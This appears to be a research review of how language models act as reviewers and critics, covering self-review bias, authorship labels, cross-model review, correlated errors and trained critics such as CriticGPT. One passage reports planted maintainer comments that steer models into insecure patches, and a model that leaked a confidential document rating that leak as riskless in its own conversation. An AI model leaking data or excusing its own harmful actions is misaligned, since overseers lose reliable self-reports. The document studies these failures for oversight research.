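Khullar and colleagues asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate work, so the models had to give a verdict wherever the work appeared. In one experiment, a model wrote patches for real software problems and rated how correct they were. It gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in its next reply, or in a fresh context with the patch in a user's message. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

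They measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a random patch that passes the tests is rated higher than a random one that fails, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The score was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. These scores are for a single judge, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. The text names Claude Sonnet 4, whereas a caption says that GPT-5 rated its own code.

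Ratings rose mainly for the patches that failed, so a threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject more of the good patches. If ratings had risen equally for all the patches, their order and the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the increase by requiring a higher rating.

In another experiment, the researchers planted fake maintainer comments in code that led models to write insecure patches. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. The largest shifts came from simulated office email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked the document. Reversals in which the original conversation produced the higher rating were a fifth to a tenth as common.

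Letting a model reason more before giving its rating did not consistently reduce the bias. Reasoning models had small blind spots in *Self-Correction Bench*, but there they were correcting errors in the middle of a solution, which is a different task from rating a finished patch.

AUROC dropped only when the judge had really written the patch and the conversation also presented it that way. It stayed at 0.99 when the researchers put another model's patches in the judge's earlier turn, as if the judge had written them, and when the judge rated its own patches in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own work in some way. But they also found shifts in a set of computer-use scenarios that none of the tested models had produced, so real authorship isn't always necessary.

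A reviewer tested on stored patches from other sources would therefore appear to work equally well in any layout, but would then do worse on its own patches in practice.

It also helps to interpret the much larger blind spot that Tsui found. Tsui's planted errors also came from other sources, yet they had a large effect when they appeared in the model's reply. The main difference is that Khullar and colleagues, unlike Tsui, asked for a judgement. Much of the blind spot may therefore come from the model failing to start checking rather than checking too leniently. A reviewer explicitly asked for a verdict avoids that failure.

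Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, and they acknowledge that the size of the bias in long working sessions is unknown.

### Self-preference and hard questions

A model might favour its own work even when nothing in the conversation indicates who wrote it, perhaps because the phrasing is familiar. Researchers usually test for this self-preference by having a model choose between its own answer and another model's. A strong model may be right to choose its own answers, so careful researchers count only the cases where its answer was worse.

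In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that this is still not enough. A question that a model answered wrongly is probably hard for it, so the model may struggle to tell which of the two answers is better. A judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer half the time, even if it has no bias towards itself.

They solved this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the competing answer the same and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference. On a set of maths problems, for example, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% of being the better choice and other models' wrong answers about 34%, which leaves 20 points of self-preference. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, the difference was negative. It favoured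 its own inferior summaries 49.2% of the time and other models' inferior summaries about 67% of the time.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 comparisons, using the designs of four earlier studies. They attribute 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the usual way to uncertainty on hard questions. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining bias was clearest in some of the larger models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The models are several generations old, so the exact share may not hold for current ones.

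A judge that chooses its own wrong answer half the time is unreliable whether it is biased or guessing, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the author's identity can't help a judge that is guessing, whereas an evidence check or a more capable judge might.

The result seems to conflict with *Verification Mirage*, which found that models accept their own wrong answers far more readily than other models', even in a fresh context. But the tasks were different. Roytburg and colleagues had each judge compare two answers, and seeing a better answer beside the wrong one may make the error easier to notice. A reviewer checking one program usually has nothing to compare it with.

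Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, looked for self-preference in ten newer models. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a list of 200, each described in one prewritten sentence. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the sentences were prewritten, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection, but a simple program could still identify the right model from its choices about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

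Without any label, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that used the same two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings. Dropping judges after seeing the results can bias the answer, but a further analysis that kept all ten and let the effect differ between them also found no significant self-preference.

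### Stating who wrote it

The same judges did respond to labels. Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with selections from another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then had the judge score each selection twice more, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the descriptions were false.

Selections labelled as the judge's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, and the real author made almost no difference. With the "own" label, the average score was 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. With the "another language model" label, it was 4.48 when true and 4.50 when false. Every judge gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges scored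 higher under the "own" label and lower under the "another language model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

Someone who tells a model that a colleague wrote its program, hoping for a fairer review, may get one that is too harsh instead. We can't tell from Chae and colleagues' scores which rating was closest to the truth, because a set of story ingredients has no correct score.

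Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship hardly affected ratings. They presented the same insecure patches to a judge as its own work, as another model's work, or without naming an author. A judge's average ratings for the three versions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The difference between its ratings in a fresh context and in the original conversation was much larger.

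The two findings are closer than they sound. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is equivalent to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, only slightly more than the half-point that Khullar and colleagues treat as small. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, which would not have stood out among the patches. The label raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

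The kind of work being judged may explain the rest of the difference. A judge can find a security hole by reading the patch, regardless of the label, but it has much less evidence when it scores the originality of a story that nobody has written. The judges also came from different generations of models, so this explanation is uncertain. Testing it would require the same judges to rate both kinds of work with the same labels.

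Another experiment gave the judge almost nothing to examine. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. It never changed an answer it could see when the advice agreed or was missing. This fits the explanation, but whenever the researchers showed the first answer, they also described it as the model's own, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the label from that of seeing an answer.

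Labels can also affect judgements about questions that have right answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option that the same model had written on request in another session. The models switched to a wrong answer 48.7% of the time when the argument had no stated author, and 55.7% when it was labelled as their own. The increase ranged from 0.5 percentage points for a small Llama model, which already switched 97% of the time without the label, to 18.7 points for a small Qwen model.

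Besides naming the model as the source of the argument, however, the note implied that the model had reached a different answer when asked the same question earlier. That could be a reasonable ground for doubt, but Nikeghbal and colleagues had in fact instructed the model to argue for the wrong option. The label made models less accurate in this test, but the researchers challenged only right answers, so they couldn't have seen any benefit from changing an answer.

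### Reviewing in a fresh session

If position and labels can bias a review, the simplest remedy is to review the work in a fresh session. Song tested this method, called Cross-Context Review, on 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts, with five errors planted in each. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every piece in the session that produced it, and again in a fresh session that contained only the finished work. Song also tested a second review in the original session, and a review in a new session that included the original request along with the work.

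Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. In the revised version of the paper, the fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.26). Both found an average of about 1.4 of the 5 errors in a piece. The fresh session reported fewer faults that Song had not planted, 3.1 compared with 4.2, though some of these may have been real.

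The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session. Song later found that 92% of the fault descriptions in one run of the same-session reviews also appeared word for word in the program that wrote the results files. Song could not confirm that the model had written them and excluded that run, which had scored well below the other two. With that run included, the fresh session would still have been significantly better. The remaining runs are also unverified, because Song has no raw model output for them. The fresh session came first in only one of the three runs.

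One difference survived the revision. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session. It found fewer of the planted errors than a single review and raised slightly more false alarms. Even this comparison is unclear, because the model wrote its reviews in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one. English may have helped the model reason, but Song's scoring program compared its findings with descriptions in Korean, which may have disadvantaged the English reviews.

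Khullar and colleagues provide a better reason to use a fresh context, because they had the same judge rate the same patches and checked its ratings against real tests. But a fresh context doesn't make a reviewer thorough. In Song's experiment, reviewers with a fresh context still missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors. Song also had fresh sessions review the paper itself. One found 15 mistakes, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the results, but overlooked wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. A later session that concentrated on the references found those errors.

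## Experiments that replace the critic with another model

A different model may have knowledge that the generator lacks, which a fresh session of the same model can't supply. Lu and colleagues looked for this advantage in 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models attempted problems from nine benchmarks, including competition maths, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life. Each model then judged its own answers, answers from models of other sizes in its family, and answers from other families.

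### Checking other models' answers

The main comparison used 21 of the models and excluded the base models. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit by verifier gain, which is how much more accurate the answers the critic accepts are than the generator's answers overall. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. The order was the same when generators retried until the critic accepted an answer.

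Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues suspected that critics favour reasoning like their own. They measured the similarity between solutions from 12 smaller models and found that critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled theirs. The gain shrank as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

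Training in reasoning sharpened the contrast between self-checking and checking other models. It raised Qwen3's accuracy on the problems by 35.4% on average and made the models much better at checking answers from other model families, but the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base models did.

A strong model may also gain little from checking itself because it already checked its work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "mistake", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The phrases don't prove that a model corrected anything, and Long and colleagues found that most rechecks of this kind change nothing. But any errors that remain after a model has looked for them are ones it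 missed, and it may well miss them again.

Verifier gain also depends on how accurate the generator is, whichever model does the checking. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the gain is 7.6 points, as in the earlier example. If the generator is right half the time, 82% of the accepted answers are right, and the gain is 32 points. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, but the models it checks from other families include some as weak as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the cross-family advantage would therefore appear even if critics had no bias.

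This doesn't directly explain why strong models accept so many of their own wrong answers. Those answers may come from hard problems, as Roytburg and colleagues argued about self-preference. But the bias that *Verification Mirage* found remained after adjusting for each critic's general leniency and for how readily critics accept each generator's errors. Critics may favour their own answers or be unable to see their own errors, and the analysis can't distinguish the two.

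Some of the cross-family comparisons pair closely related models. The "DeepSeek" models, for example, are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model, yet when one of them checks an answer from Qwen2.5, the comparison counts as cross-family. This probably makes the benefit of an unrelated critic look smaller than it is.

Critics also brought larger gains in maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in questions of fact, where a critic needs much the same knowledge as the generator. But models may check answers poorly even on tasks that look easy to check. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems, including programming problems.

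### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other's code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard programming problems. The problems were published after the models' training cutoffs, so neither model could have memorised the solutions. One model wrote a program. Then either the same model or the other one received the problem and the program, looked for bugs and returned a final version. The reviewer could not run any code, and it could return the program unchanged. A final program counted as working if it passed hidden tests.

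| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% pass | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% pass | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 18 points, but GPT-5.5 gained 13 points by reviewing its own programs. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a different model. The other five points amount to six programs, and Claude's much greater skill at solving these problems could explain them.

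Claude working alone did better than either mixed pair. It passed two more problems than GPT-5.5 did with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem versus $0.44). Because the reviewer had to return a complete program, Claude may sometimes have solved the problem from scratch instead of criticising the program it was given. Someone with access to the stronger model could ask it to write the program instead of reviewing one.

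GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs reduced the number that worked from 106 to 96. It fixed 3 of the 10 failing programs but broke 13 working ones, which it had many more chances to do because most of the programs already worked. If a different model notices errors that the generator can't see, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more of the failing programs than Claude did. Each fixed three, though ten failures are too few to rule out a difference.

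In one case, Claude had written a working program that used a sorted list to find medians. GPT-5.5 replaced it with a different method, and the new version failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5.5 tended to start over when it was unsure, whereas Claude usually repaired only one part, but they didn't count how often this happened. A reviewer that could run both versions on the same inputs might have noticed that they gave different results.

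Some of the repairs had little to do with criticism. In one of the 26 programs it fixed, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing system from reading GPT-5.5's code. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many fixes were like this, so the gain may overstate how many bugs Claude found.

They recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5 and not the reverse. Both halves of that advice have some statistical support, although the harm to Claude's programs from GPT-5.5's review only just reached significance (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The two mixed pairs did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.14).

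### Combining reviews from two models

In the code-review experiment, a critic could notice a bug and still fail to fix it. Song avoided this problem by asking reviewers only to list faults. Claude had reviewed 30 pieces of work in fresh sessions, and each piece contained five planted errors. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the same pieces. Given only the finished work, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1%, not significantly higher than Claude's 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 27.0%.

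Claude and GPT-5.4 had similar averages but different strengths. Claude scored 40.7% on code and 24.5% on technical documents, while GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% on code and 40.7% on documents. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they suggest that two models could be more useful together than either is alone.

Together, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found only 64 (42.7%). Both pairs had two reviews, so an extra attempt doesn't explain the difference. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, the GPT-5.4 pair found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, and the difference was not significant. Claude may simply have been the weaker reviewer of this material.

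Claude's results also varied widely between runs. It found 56 errors in the run Song used for this comparison, but 37 and 29 in the other two. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The language problem mentioned earlier may also have lowered Claude's score, since Claude wrote most of its main-run reviews in English.

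Even so, the two models were far from independent. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors and Claude found 56, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85 different errors, but they would have found about 96 if their findings had been independent. The counts imply an error correlation of about 0.31.

A different model also raises its own false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool in the work did not exist, which could easily happen if the reviewer's training ended before the tool came out. A simple keyword search identified these cases, so the exact share is uncertain.

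### Errors that different models share

Correlated errors are common in much larger collections of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

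Some of this agreement comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, for people as well as models. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case two models that give the right answer will appear to share an error.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. The errors of more accurate models also coincided more often, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies. Replacing one leading model with another may therefore bring less independence than replacing one weak model with another.

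Outsiders can't always tell which models are alike. On HELM, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Another experiment used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It gave too little credit to more accurate models. The experiment probably overstates the problem for real critics, which can read the other model's reasoning and revise their judgments.

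A critic that works differently from a language model may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had ordinary language models and Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text, rate essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria. They examined 84 ratings on which Jev was confident but disagreed with the human raters. Three language models gave the same rating as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

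Some of these may not be errors. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 cases, and they had disagreed with one another on 62 of those. But the overlap limits the value of a second judge. Passing Jev's least confident ratings to one of the language models never raised accuracy more than 2.7 points above that of the best single judge.

Gorbett and colleagues studied whether judges from different families share fewer errors. They tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on fixed sets of true and false claims covering simple facts, common misconceptions, film reviews and questions about short texts. To compare families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity, instead of what the model said about each claim.

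They built two kinds of probe. The first kind gave the average correlations used earlier, 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% within a family to 8.9% across families. With the second kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The share rose because two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and their below-average accuracy cancelled out the benefit of those pairs' lower correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues left these two models out, the share was 8.4% both within and across families with this kind of probe. With the other kind, it still fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. In a further comparison of similarly sized models, the difference in correlation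 was no longer statistically significant.

Individual pairs of models varied far more than the averages. The share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the models and the set of claims. Someone choosing a critic would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking whether the two models come from different companies.

The accuracy of each judge had a clearer effect. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the judges to accept the same share of claims, two models' own yes-or-no answers were both wrong on 13.3% of the false claims, compared with 9.1% for two probes. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the models' answers, so the improvement came from each probe being right more often. A detector that read the activity of both models was no better at finding the shared errors than one that read only the better model.

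### Why the benefit looks large in one study and small in another

Lu and colleagues found a clear advantage for critics from other families, while Gorbett and colleagues found almost none. Much of the difference comes from what they compared. The largest contrast in Lu and colleagues' results is between models checking their own work and models checking work from another family. Gorbett and colleagues had no model judge its own work, so they could compare only related models with unrelated ones. Both results would make sense if most of the benefit came from using a critic other than the generator, and much less from the choice of family.

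Another difference is that Lu and colleagues' critics wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, while Gorbett and colleagues' models judged claims without writing any. Lu and colleagues' critics helped most in maths and logic, where working through an answer can expose a mistake. Many of the claims that Gorbett and colleagues' models judged concerned questions of fact, where Lu and colleagues found smaller gains.

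The measures also differ. Lu and colleagues count errors that the generator made, while Gorbett and colleagues count errors as a share of all false claims. A small difference in the second measure can mean a larger one in the first, but here it isn't much larger. Excluding the two single-model families, the average error rates imply that when one probe accepted a false claim, the other accepted it about 46% of the time within a family and 43% across families. For independent probes, the figure would have been about 21%.

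That calculation still uses claims that the researchers chose, and a model's own errors may be harder for other models in its family to detect. A better test would give the same wrong answers to three models that are equally good at solving the problems: the model that wrote the answers, another from its family and one from a different family. The experiments with Claude and GPT come closest, but the models in both may have differed in skill as well as family.

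## Experiments with models trained to be critics

Most of the critics described so far were general-purpose models that researchers asked for criticism. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models specifically to criticise summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, the model criticised a summary for placing a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game.

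People wrote examples for the models to imitate of several tasks, including summarising, giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had faults, stating a fault, and revising the summary. One model learned all these tasks, so the critic had the same knowledge as the generator.

### Detecting a fault and stating it

A model may be able to tell that a summary is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries in answer to the same question, then used two methods to pick the better one. The first compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each summary. For the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged whether the stated fault was real and how serious it was, and the summary with the less serious fault won.

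Selecting summaries by the model's verdicts gave better results than selecting them by its critiques, and the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger. Verdicts also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may detect faults in a summary that their critiques don't mention. They also suggest that the verdicts may depend partly on writing style, if some people's summaries tend to attract more complaints. A verdict based on style would not rest on a particular fault that a critique could state.

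The critiques were still useful to people. The researchers asked some writers to hide a fault in a summary, then asked other people to find as many faults as they could. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found the hidden fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. Their criticisms were valid about as often: the writers accepted 71% of them, compared with 73% from people who worked alone.

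The benefit for the model's own revisions was less clear. Critiques improved them only when the model wrote several and kept the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without any critique and keeping the best may have worked even better.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for code, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT whose programs it reviewed started from the same model and differed only in their later training.

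Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic sometimes missed it. The researchers therefore knew where these bugs were. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to look for.

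Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The last step is a search that takes place during the review itself. The system makes the critic quote part of the program and comment on it, tries several continuations, and keeps the most promising ones. After producing 28 candidate critiques, it chooses the one with the highest value of

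reward model's score + length setting × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique scores 3 and comments on four passages, while another scores 4 and comments on one. At a length setting of 0.5, the longer critique ranks higher, with 5 to the other's 4.5. At 0.1, the shorter one ranks higher, with 4.1 to 3.4. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented ones, so developers can use this setting to trade missed bugs against false alarms without retraining the critic.

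Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Much of the advantage over people therefore existed before the special training. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. They also trained a version of ChatGPT whose amount of later training was closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without the search found more of the naturally occurring bugs than this version, and more of its complaints were right.

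On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to the paper's abstract. OpenAI's announcement gives the same figure, but for how often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people who worked alone. They also reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself, though more than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so people helped mainly by removing false alarms.

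CriticGPT also helped people reconsider ChatGPT answers that an earlier reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. Second reviewers lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases when they saw a critique reporting a problem, and in 6% when they saw no critique. Part of the difference must come from selection, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

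These two studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their models are several generations old, and CriticGPT mostly reviewed short programs that it could not run. To build OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole project and let it run code, which helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved it further.

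They also tested how many known bugs the reviewer found when it had less time to reason. It found more in human-written code than in code by Codex, which is the same underlying model as the reviewer, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as its time was cut. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could Codex's remaining bugs being harder to find. The test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed.

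### The two stages of Critique-RL

Contractors' rankings are expensive, so later researchers have often trained critics on problems with known answers. One simple method is to have a critic comment on an answer, let the generator revise it, and reward the critic if the revised answer is right. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that critics trained this way remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

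The critic was trained with each of three rewards. The first depended on whether the revised answer was right, and the second on how much better it was than the original. Both produced cautious critics, which protected right answers but didn't get many wrong ones corrected. The third gave 1 point for a corrected answer but only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. This produced aggressive critics, which got more errors corrected but also led the generator to change more right answers to wrong ones. With each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

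Suppose, for example, that the generator keeps any answer the critic approves, but when the critic objects, it repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones. Under the first reward, the critic should approve any answer with more than a 40% chance of being right, including some that are probably wrong. Under the third, it should object to any answer with less than about a 77% chance of being right, including many that are probably right. The second reward leads to the same choices as the first because it differs only in subtracting the original answer's score, which the critic can't change.

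Xi and colleagues therefore divided the training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward when its verdict on the original answer is correct, whatever the generator does next. In the second, it gets a reward when the revised answer is correct, a smaller reward when its verdict is correct, and a penalty for moving too far from the critic that the first stage produced.

With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the method raised accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4%. The best critic trained only on the revised answers raised it to 53.9%. The difference was larger for the critics' verdicts, of which 85.2% were correct with the method and 71.4% with the other critic.

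Verdict accuracy can be misleading when the answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. In a test with a smaller generator, a critic trained only to imitate examples gave correct verdicts 66.5% of the time. The generator got 63.1% of the problems wrong, so calling every answer wrong would have been almost as accurate. Xi and colleagues' critic reached 82.8% on the same problems.

With the smaller generator, leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy after revision only slightly, from 48.6% to 47.6%. The second stage also rewards correct verdicts, so that reward seems to matter more than the separate first stage. Training on verdicts alone gave an accuracy of 45.9%.

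The revisions required extra computation, but using a similar amount to generate independent answers and take a majority vote worked less well. The comparison excludes the computation used to train the critic.

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts also doesn't ensure that its reasons are right. A critic can correctly classify an answer as wrong but identify a valid step as the error. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore adds meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported errors exist.

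### A critic fitted to one generator

Even an accurate critique is little use if the generator can't act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compared larger and smaller critics on creative writing. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but when the same model made the revisions, the results improved little on average. Larger revisers gained more from the same critiques, much as Yang and colleagues found in their experiments on revision.

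They therefore trained a critic for one generator, Qwen3-8B, starting from a copy of that model. For each draft, the critic wrote four critiques and the generator wrote a separate revision from each. Because creative writing has no answer key, a much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, supplied the reward by scoring each critique on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it and whether the revision reduced that weakness.

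The first drafts scored 72.33 on WritingBench. The table shows how much a single revision by the same generator raised this score with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback on the draft | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critique from gpt-oss-120B, without special training | 1.49 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for critique quality alone | 1.90 |
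| Critique from a critic rewarded for better revisions alone | 2.11 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for the whole process | 2.78 |

Comments written for a different draft helped less than no comments, so the trained critic's advantage came from comments specific to the draft it was reviewing. The critic also outperformed another developer's model with 15 times as many parameters. But the larger model supplied the training reward, so some of the critic's skill probably came from it. The larger model may have been better at recognising useful advice after seeing the revision than at writing it. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored a sample of the critiques, it chose the same best critique as the larger model for 89.5% of the prompts, so the reward didn't depend heavily on one judge's preferences.

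Kim and colleagues then tested whether the critic had to match the generator. They trained three critics from the same starting point, each fitted to a different generator, and used their critiques to train Qwen3-8B to write better first drafts. Qwen3-8B scored 76.0 with the critic fitted to it, 75.1 with the one fitted to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 74.6 with the one fitted to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to matching, but the best critic had also trained with the largest generator, which could carry out more demanding advice. A further experiment could test these explanations by giving a small generator two critics, one fitted to it and one fitted to a larger generator. If matching matters most, the small generator should score higher with the critic fitted to it.

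A critic can also become outdated as the generator improves. Alternating updates to the critic and generator over three rounds raised the score to 76.7, compared with 76.0 when each was trained in a single round on the same total number of examples. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the version with alternating updates on 36 and the other on 5. *AudioRSI* also found that it helped to replace the critic as the generator changed, provided the replacements weren't too frequent.

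### Training critique into the generator

Researchers can also train a single model to be both generator and critic. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), Xu, Lan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write a short critique after each step of a maths solution, followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect.

The model first imitated about 5,000 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5. At this stage it approved nearly everything, accepting 98.8% of its right answers and catching only 11.4% of its wrong ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers and proper formatting, and the model caught 21.2% of its wrong answers. Adding a reward for judging the final answer correctly raised this figure to 42.6%, but it also raised false alarms from 4.3% to 10.2% of right answers.

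Training raised the share of problems the model solved from 41.2% to 48.4%. Writing critiques as it worked didn't help it solve more, since it solved 48.5% when instructed to leave them out. The critiques were useful only for showing readers which steps to doubt.

Xu and colleagues also compared the model's verdicts on individual steps with those of seven separate critics. They used F1, which here combines the share of correct steps accepted with the share of wrong steps caught. The model scored 67.4% and the best separate critic 65.9%, even though the researchers chose the most favourable threshold for each separate critic.

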